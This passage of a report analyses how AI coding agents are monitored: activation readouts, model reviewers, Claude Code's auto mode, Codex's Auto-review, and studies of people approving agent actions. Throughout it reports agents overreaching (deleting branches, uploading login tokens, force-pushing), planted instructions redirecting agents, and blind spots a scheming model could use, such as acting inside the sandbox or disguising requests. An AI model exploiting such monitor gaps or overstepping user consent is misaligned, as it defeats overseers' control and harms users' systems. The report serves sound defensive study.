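| The same action when authorised | 0.916 | 0.949 | −0.037 |
| Both | 0.941 | 0.944 | −0.022 |

The monitor was slightly better than the readout overall and clearly better on the hardest comparison, where the permission is written in the text and a model can look it up. The readout's small lead on the agent's other actions could be due to chance. At its threshold, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the agent.

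This is a forecast only in a narrow sense, because the agent has already planned the action and is about to write it down. In distinguishing the action from the agent's other actions, the readout scored 0.756 one action earlier and 0.660 two actions earlier, and a text classifier did slightly better at both points. The readout can therefore be used to stop an action in time, but it gives little early warning.

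In live sessions, Fayyazi and colleagues responded to the first flag by adjusting the agent's internal state and having it write the turn again. They sent later flags to a simulated approver. The share of unauthorised tasks with violations fell from 70% to 9% for Gemma-4, but only from 78% to 60% for gpt-oss.

When the system checked only the turn in which Gemma-4 was about to commit a violation, 70% of the violations it prevented happened later in the session anyway. This supports continuous monitoring, at least for agents that keep trying.

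### What a readout costs

Computing the score took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor and used about a billionth of the monitor's compute. This assumes the serving software provides the model's internal state. If the system has to run the text through the model again to get it, each check takes 32 to 97 milliseconds, which is still at least 300 times faster than the monitor's 33 seconds.

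Published timings often leave out the time needed to move the state from the GPU to the processor. For example, *MCAIR* (2026) gives less than 0.2 milliseconds per call for a similar classifier, excluding this transfer.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DART, a monitor that measures how far each new message or tool result moves the agent's internal state in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, and adds up the movements. DART took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. One of the agents needed 3.9 seconds for a whole step, and a rival method that simulates possible futures added 6.7 seconds.

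Wang and colleagues ran DART on a desktop Apple computer and had it reread the entire context each time, so they treat these figures as an upper limit. The final calculation took about 0.02 milliseconds.

Unlike CUSUM, DART has no floor at zero for its running total, so harmless steps can push the total below zero before an attack arrives. This happened on a benchmark where harmful instructions were scattered through otherwise normal sessions, and the monitor caught only 7% to 40% of attacks. Wang and colleagues then removed the components of the direction that tracked ordinary tool use. The catch rate rose to between 60% and 85%, with no false alarms in the test and no extra computation while the agent runs.

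A readout can also run at every token. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built one to detect people using a 501-billion-parameter model for cyberattacks. With 64 simultaneous users, the readout reduced the model's output by 0.6%, not counting the additional GPU that ran the readout.

The readout caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, when each could flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Language models labelled both these passages and the readout's training data in the same way, which probably helped the readout.

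### A readout that calls a larger model

An operator can combine the two kinds of monitor in a cascade, where a readout checks everything and a language model reviews what the readout flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first test that needed little compute rejected most of the picture.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed to stop people from getting weapons information from its chat models. In an earlier version, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a classifier roughly three times its size. The small model used 77% of the total compute because it processed all of the traffic: (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.1) ≈ 0.77.

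Replacing the first stage with a readout cut the system's compute by a factor of about 8, to less than 1/40 of what running a single large classifier on all traffic would use. Eliminating 77% of the compute would cut the total by a factor of only about 4, so the second stage must also have used less compute per run or run less often. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that readouts and text classifiers pick up partly different signals, which is useful in a cascade. But they tested conversations about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, where legitimate requests are perhaps easier to tell apart from harmful ones than legitimate pushes or deletions are.

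Fayyazi and colleagues tested a model that reviewed agents' requests for approval and passed unclear cases to a person. It approved nothing harmful among 87 new requests, and about a quarter of all 608 requests reached a person. They replayed logged requests, so the test doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to the model's decisions.

### Caching what has not changed

Yang's AgentTrust limits how much of a growing session its reviewer has to reread:

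- If the request is identical to an earlier one, it reuses the verdict.
- If less than 20% of the text has changed, and only at the end, it sends the model the new text and a summary of the previous verdict.
- Otherwise, it sends everything.

Yang tested this on simulated sessions of 50 turns, each starting with about 6,000 tokens of context. Caching reduced the tokens per session from about 750,000 to 96,000, an average saving of 87%. The second method handled 89% of the turns. Savings would be smaller in short sessions or if the agent often rewrote earlier text.

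The test used no model, so it did not measure whether the verdicts stay as good. A summary can lose a detail that matters later, as one type of ledger did with a purchase amount. Caching by the model provider is safer because the reviewer still has all the earlier text.

### The bug fix under three regimes

If Gemma-4 is the agent in the ten-step bug fix, at 8.8 seconds per turn, it needs 88 seconds for its own work, not counting tools. The table shows how much time blocking review would add with the 33-second monitor and with one as fast as Safety Sentry. The figures for the third regime are based on 97 milliseconds per readout and one false alarm per session, which is about what Fayyazi and colleagues measured for one of their agents on authorised tasks.

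| Regime | Model reviews | Wait, 33-second monitor | Wait, 1.57-second monitor | Compute of the 33-second monitor, relative to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 10 | 5.5 minutes | 16 seconds | 41 times |
| Review at boundaries | 5 | 2.8 minutes | 8 seconds | About 21 times |
| Readout throughout, review on alarm | 1 | 34 seconds | 3 seconds | About 4 times |

Whether monitoring is checkpoint-triggered or continuous greatly affects review time with the slow monitor. It makes little difference with the fast monitor, which can review every action in less time than the slow one takes for a single review. These timings don't show whether the fast monitor's reviews are good enough.

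The waiting times depend on the GPU, batching, the size of the monitor, and how much it writes. The compute ratios don't depend on the GPU, but they do depend on the size of the monitor relative to the agent. If Qwen3.8 were the agent, full review would take 4 times the agent's compute instead of 41 times. The boundary figure is slightly too low because a reviewer that reads the whole log also has to read the steps it skipped.

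Letting the agent continue during the review removes the wait, but the slow monitor can't keep up. If it reviews one action at a time, its verdict on the push at step 10 arrives about four minutes after the push. Running several reviews in parallel shortens the lag to 33 seconds but requires more GPUs.

The regimes also catch different things. The readout responds to whether the agent believes an action is unauthorised, so it will probably flag the agent knowingly using a password it isn't supposed to have, even at a step that isn't on the list of boundaries. It will probably miss a case where instructions planted in the bug report trick the agent into believing the user wants the password sent out.

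In the AgentDojo tests, the original readout flagged 7% to 9% of the actions that followed planted instructions. After Fayyazi and colleagues retrained it on examples from 29 of the benchmark's tasks, it flagged 88% to 89%. Boundary review doesn't depend on what the agent believes, so an operator could keep it for pushes and other irreversible steps and use the readout for the steps in between.

### Where readouts fall short

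A readout requires access to the model's internal state. The company that runs a model and anyone who runs an open-weight model have this access, but a customer who uses a model over the internet usually doesn't. Many operators can therefore use only the other kind of monitor, a language model that reads the text.

Each model also needs its own readout, because the same numbers mean different things in different models. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each of their six models. Fitting takes minutes, and developers can reuse old sessions by running them through the new model, as Alfano and colleagues did. But they need labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. When Fayyazi and colleagues left one type of rule out of the training data at a time, the average score for telling unauthorised actions from authorised ones fell from 0.90 to 0.81, and the score for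 rules about budgets and service limits fell to 0.64.

A readout also gives no reasons that a person can check. Wang and colleagues examined one such direction and found that it flagged 98% of harmless planted instructions. It mostly detected that an instruction had been planted, which nobody could have learned from the score. DART can at least identify the message or tool result that changed the total most, which was the right one about 80% of the time for five of the six models.

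*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) built classifiers from short logical rules over interpretable features of the model's internal state. A typical rule combines about four features. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point less accurate than ones that used all 16,000 features, and running 1,000 of them at once slowed the model by 2% to 3%. A person can check such a rule but still has to trust that each feature's label is accurate.

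## Boundary reviewers in everyday use

Two widely used coding agents come with a gated reviewer, and their makers publish figures on how it behaves. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex a month later. In both products, most actions run without review, and a language model reviews the rest before they run. The model replaces the user, who was previously asked to approve each of those actions and nearly always did.

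### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents misbehaved. In one, an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would have approved. Anthropic tuned the reviewer to catch both overeagerness and honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting a shared resource that it took for a test copy.

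The harness sorts each action in this order:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, for example one that allows a particular test command.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can inspect them later with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web fetches, new agents and file operations outside the project.

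Users' own rules could have undermined this review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which in practice allows any program to run. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on.

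The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a filter that answers yes or no, in a single token, to whether to block the action, and it is prompted to err on the side of blocking. Most reviewed actions pass this filter, so they are delayed by only one token of output. If the filter answers yes, the model reconsiders the action and reasons in writing before deciding. The prompts for the two stages differ only in the last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the filter's computation.

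The prompt contains more than 20 rules about what to block, and an instruction to judge an action by what it would do rather than by how the command is worded. If the agent runs a script it wrote, the reviewer evaluates the script itself. The reviewer can see the script because the edit that created it is in the transcript, even though that edit skipped review.

Under the prompt, the reviewer also treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This settles the case where a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, which no fixed rule could settle. The reviewer should block a mass deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

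The reviewer inspects actions before they run. A separate classifier, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe passes it to the agent with a warning. An attacker therefore has to get a planted instruction past the probe and the resulting action past the reviewer.

### What the reviewer does not read

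The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Leaving out the results keeps any instructions planted in them from reaching the reviewer, and Anthropic says the reviewer rarely needs the results. For example, if a file contains instructions to send passwords to an unknown address and the agent tries to follow them, the attempt is suspicious even if the reviewer hasn't seen the file.

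The reviewer can't tell where the agent got the details of an action. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for better protection against planted text. It also tried a version that read only the tool calls, which missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

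The reviewer's input has changed since March. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, when Claude Code itself requests a review, it now also leaves out read-only lookups, such as file reads, and adds the project's standing instructions. The harness checks for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and reports the result to the reviewer.

A reviewer that isn't shown file reads can't enforce the rule "send nothing out after reading a secret", because when it judges the push at step 10 of the bug fix, it has no record of the file read at step 6. It can still catch an obvious leak by recognising a password in an edit or a command.

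A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push until I've looked". The reviewer treats this as a reason to block, but it has to find the message in the transcript each time. If the harness shortens the history of a long session, it can remove the message, and the reviewer then no longer enforces the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

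### Delegation and denials

When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the reviewer first checks the task and can refuse it. The second agent's actions go through the same sorting as the first agent's. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer reads its work and final report.

A flag on returned work only adds a warning to the top of the report. The first agent still reads the report and has to decide how far to trust it, so this check is weaker than the one on delegation.

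If the reviewer denies an action, the agent gets the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Originally, the harness ended the session at that point if no user was present. Anthropic says an unattended run now continues and only the blocked action fails. The reviewer still checks later actions.

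The harness also blocks an action when the reviewer returns no usable verdict, for instance because a safety filter refused the review request. Zhang and colleagues similarly counted refusals as flags. Auto mode doesn't count these refusals towards the limits of 3 and 20.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

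| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage upheld about 5% of the filter's false alarms and about 89% of its real ones, so it released about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught. These rates are fairly close to those of the careful second reviewer imagined earlier, which upheld 1% of false alarms and 90% of real ones. The reasoning stage was also much better at clearing false alarms than Shavit's reviewer, which upheld about three quarters of them.

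As calculated earlier, if errors were independent and occurred on 0.4% of actions, 55% of harmless 200-action sessions would include a false block. Users can tolerate this because a block normally leads to just one retry. In practice, fewer sessions seem to include a block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial. Independent errors at 0.4% would produce that rate if sessions were only 26 actions long, so either Gusto's sessions are short or the errors cluster, as false alarms often do.

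Most blocks are probably mistakes. If one action in 10,000 were overreaching, the reviewer would have an 83% chance of blocking it and would also block about 40 of the harmless actions, so about one block in 49 would be justified. That ratio would be very poor for a human security team, but here the agent handles most of the blocks.

The reviewer's 17% miss rate on such actions comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 30% (Wilson's method). The filter's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

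The true miss rate may also be higher than 17%. The 52 cases include only overreach that somebody noticed, which may be easier to recognise. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the filter and to compare options for what the reviewer should read, so the design may fit these cases better than new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The reviewer identified the force-push but took the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for something similar. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

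The reasoning stage can easily make this mistake because its job is to clear false alarms, often by finding evidence that the user wanted the action. The reviewer did better on synthetic leaks, where the interval for the miss rate is 4% to 7%, possibly because it doesn't have to interpret a vague request to recognize that passwords shouldn't go to a stranger.

The current rules are stricter about consent. To clear a block on force-pushing, the user's message must name the branch, so "you can force-push" is not enough. Anthropic also has a category of hard denies, including leaking data, that no user request can override in auto mode.

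Hard denies are useful when the user's request is itself harmful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a tester tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions, and Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that checks only whether the user wanted an action has no reason to block it in such cases.

The March figures come from a reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and the rules have also changed, so the current error rates may be quite different.

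### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex's sandbox determines which actions need approval. By default, the agent can read files, edit inside set folders and run local commands without network access. It has to ask for anything beyond that. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user. This second agent runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

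OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what triggers a review: commands that need extra permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites in the agent's browser, and calls to outside tools that require approval.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
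| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted a person for only 3 of 720 reviewed actions, whereas manual approval would have done so for all of them. The ratio depends on the sandbox settings and the kind of work, but OpenAI estimates that sessions generally stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

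The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so the reviewer may have been right to deny some of the other 0.9%, and that figure is not quite a false positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with auto mode's 0.4%, because Anthropic doesn't state how many of its 10,000 tool calls would have skipped the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on several sets of harmful actions:

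| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running outside code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same, plus destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, scored by trajectory | 96.1% |

Most of the extra misses in the third test were reportedly actions that the reviewer rated too minor to deny, and researchers reportedly often agreed. The fall from 99.3% to 90.2% therefore partly reflects disagreement over what counts as harmful.

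The MonitoringBench result counts a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so false alarms can inflate the result. And if some of the rejected actions could have run inside the sandbox, the reviewer would never have received them in ordinary use.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's test and auto mode caught 83% in Anthropic's, but these figures don't establish that Auto-review catches more. OpenAI used synthetic cases while Anthropic used real ones, and 90.3% is within the confidence interval for Anthropic's result, which is based on 52 cases.

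The two reviewers also read different things. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer gets a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs, but not its private reasoning. It can also look things up itself, but rarely does. It could therefore check where job abc123 came from, which auto mode's reviewer can't. But it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to planted text. Anthropic's reviewer performed worse when it read this material, but OpenAI's may not, because it uses a different model and prompt.

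Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. Ten in 50 is about 20 times the denial rate in OpenAI's snapshot, so ordinary false alarms should almost never trigger that limit. Auto mode's limit is 20 denials over the whole session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent would reach it through false alarms alone after about 5,000 actions on average. The limit hardly matters in a short session, but it could interrupt an agent that works for days without doing anything wrong.

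Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or it could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. They recommend other methods for addressing scheming, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

OpenAI (2026) describes how it covers some of the rest internally. Codex logs the user's requests, tool results and approval decisions. When security software on a computer reports that Codex did something unusual, another AI agent reads these logs and helps the security team work out whether it was expected behaviour, a mistake or something worse. This review happens after the fact and starts with an alert, so it still misses harm that the security software doesn't flag.

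### Where each product draws the line

The bug fix shows how differently the two gates work. The table assumes default settings, no extra rules from the user, and tests that don't need the network:

| Step | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the bug report | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| 2, 3, 8. Read and edit project files | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| 4. Install a package | Reviewed | Reviewed |
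| 5, 9. Run the tests | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
| 6. Read a settings file outside the project | Asks the user the first time | Not reviewed |
| 7. Ask a second agent for a test | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
| 10. Commit and push | Reviewed | Reviewed |

Auto mode's reviewer checks six of the ten steps and Auto-review checks three. Auto mode selects actions for review mainly by type, so shell commands go to the reviewer even if they only affect the project, while Auto-review selects them by what they can reach.

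Suppose the agent uses a shell command to delete an old data file that has no backup from the project folder. Auto mode sends the command to the reviewer, whose default rules forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Codex can run the same command without review, because the file is in a folder the agent may change.

Codex has the advantage when a command does more than its text suggests. If a test script tries to contact an outside server, the sandbox blocks the connection regardless of the command's text. A reviewer that approves the script from its text cannot block the connection afterward. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode. Anthropic says the sandbox alone cut permission prompts by 84%, and argues that a model reviewer also needs enforced limits because it will always miss something.

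Neither company's recall figures count the harmful actions that its gate doesn't check. If Auto-review catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, but a third of harmful actions happen inside the sandbox, where it doesn't check them, its overall recall is 60%. The one-third is hypothetical, and neither company publishes the real share. Harm inside a sandbox is usually less serious, so missing it would reduce the damage prevented by less than it reduces recall.

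The boundaries also change. In March, auto mode's default rules blocked pushes directly to a repository's main branch. Anthropic now allows pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, unless the branch's name marks it as a release or deployment target. The reviewer still checks what the push contains. This should reduce false alarms, but it relies more on the reviewer's ability to recognise bad content, particularly where a push to the main branch starts a deployment. Operators can add a rule requiring a person to approve each push.

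When a reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises operators to adjust the sandbox, for example by letting the agent edit one more folder. Loosening the reviewer's instructions instead could also lead it to approve unusual requests. A broad exception such as "allow anything that starts with `python`" is worse still because it removes the boundary.

### From option to default

Auto mode started as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions extended this to all plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

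To support the change, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

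The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones in each group, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions may well be flagged more often, since agents in auto mode can work longer without stopping. If they are flagged less often, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

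The users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic had told them not to rely on it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, they did more of the dangerous work under manual approval, and those sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. Self-selection also makes it harder to interpret Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests.

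The comparison is still useful because it covers real work and real harm rather than constructed cases. It is some evidence that auto mode isn't much more dangerous than the manual approval it replaced, but it can't establish that auto mode is more than twice as safe.

Anthropic could make a better comparison with the August rollout by counting serious harm across all sessions on the affected plans before and after the switch, regardless of which mode each user used. Users' choices would then affect the result much less, although changes in the agent's model over the same weeks could still affect it. A controlled experiment avoids both problems by showing people and the reviewer the same dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

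## Studies of people approving agent actions

A permission prompt is a checkpoint with a person as the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped 13.6% of a set of dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89% of the same set.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

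The published totals are enough to work out how the two kinds of reviewer overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Chance can't explain an 800 to 6 split. The table also shows the effect of combining the two. If a command ran only when both approved it, the pair would stop 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. If testers could overrule auto mode's blocks, the pair would stop only 13.0%, because testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode blocked. People would probably take more care over a command that a model had just blocked, so the real drop should be smaller. Still, the risk of a drop is a good reason to send a block back to the agent first, as auto mode does, instead of asking the user to decide.

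Testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. A tester who refused prompts at random at that rate would have stopped about 3% of the dangerous commands, nearly as many as testers did after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

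Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, in which case some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused, so the experiment measures recall but not false positives.

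The testers were not risking anything of their own, and any who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to study each command. The human figure is therefore probably too low for people working on their own systems, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have raised it.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, a week before making it the default. The blogger Simon Willison recalls that an Anthropic employee had already told a conference audience that the main risks were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't check whether they suited auto mode's rules. The choice of commands alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is best read as an estimate for people with little at stake.

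### Approvals in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nearly all requests are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that many of them read the plans. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so this doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

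Many users have effectively switched off approval prompts for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule allowing an interpreter such as Python, which has much the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of the 49.5% who had written a shell rule, so the combined share of all active command-line users could be either 48% or about 24%.

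A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If users in the other three quarters caught dangerous commands as often as the testers did, manual approval would catch about 10% of them overall (0.75 × 13.6%). Broad rules would reduce that further.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line, which gives users less information than previews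 of changes or plans do.

### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed developers about how careful they are with an agent's code and with its actions. They recruited respondents through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 of the rest because people had completed them suspiciously fast. Nearly two thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. The sample is not representative of developers in general, and the strict screening may have removed some honest answers.

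Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without looking closely. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How carefully developers review code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they review actions.

The 61% sounds worse than it is, because respondents were counted if even one of seven action types applied to them. For individual types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be sensible.

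Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more prompts without close review. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, looked more closely at four sensitive types of action.

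Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
- 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely.

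Respondents could choose several answers. The share who say they read carefully is more than three times the share of Anthropic's testers who stopped the dangerous command. Differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap, but people may also overstate how carefully they read, or read a command without working out what it would do.

### Changing what the prompt shows

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and a person who sees only the request, like one of Schneider's monitors without memory, doesn't see the earlier copying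 that makes it unsafe.

Each group of 20 people used one of four interfaces:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

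The fourth interface told people that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked that statement to the log. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The fourth interface may not have improved on the third, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence also didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the fourth interface.

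Better prompts take longer to read. People took about 17 seconds longer per decision with the fourth interface than with the first, or about 28 minutes over a hundred prompts.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people catch more overreach when they are asked for approval less often. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who were asked to approve all 18 actions let 40.3% of the overreach through. When a model approved eight routine actions and left people the other ten, they let 46.1% through.

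The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more discerning. People spent longer on each prompt when there were fewer, about 12 seconds compared with 8, perhaps because the remaining requests were harder to judge. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an operator cut 200 prompts to 20.

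A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they were then asked about. Yan can't tell why this rate was higher, because the rules determined which requests people saw. But the result shows that an "ask me" rule is a weak safeguard if the person usually says yes.

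### Why rare dangers are hard to catch

Participants refused far more bad requests in the two independent experiments than in Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous:

| Experiment | Bad requests | Refused with an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The rarity of violations probably explains part of this. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in images that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary agent work.

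The drop after 50 prompts resembles what psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. The comparison is loose because answering prompts is less monotonous than watching a dial, but both tasks require attention to a long series of events, few of which matter.

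In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, whereas participants in the other two experiments only had to supervise. The three experiments differ in too many ways to separate the effect of competing work from that of rarity.

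Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add a longer-term problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. When a system does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. As agents improve, their human reviewers could therefore become worse at reviewing.

### Which decisions to leave to people

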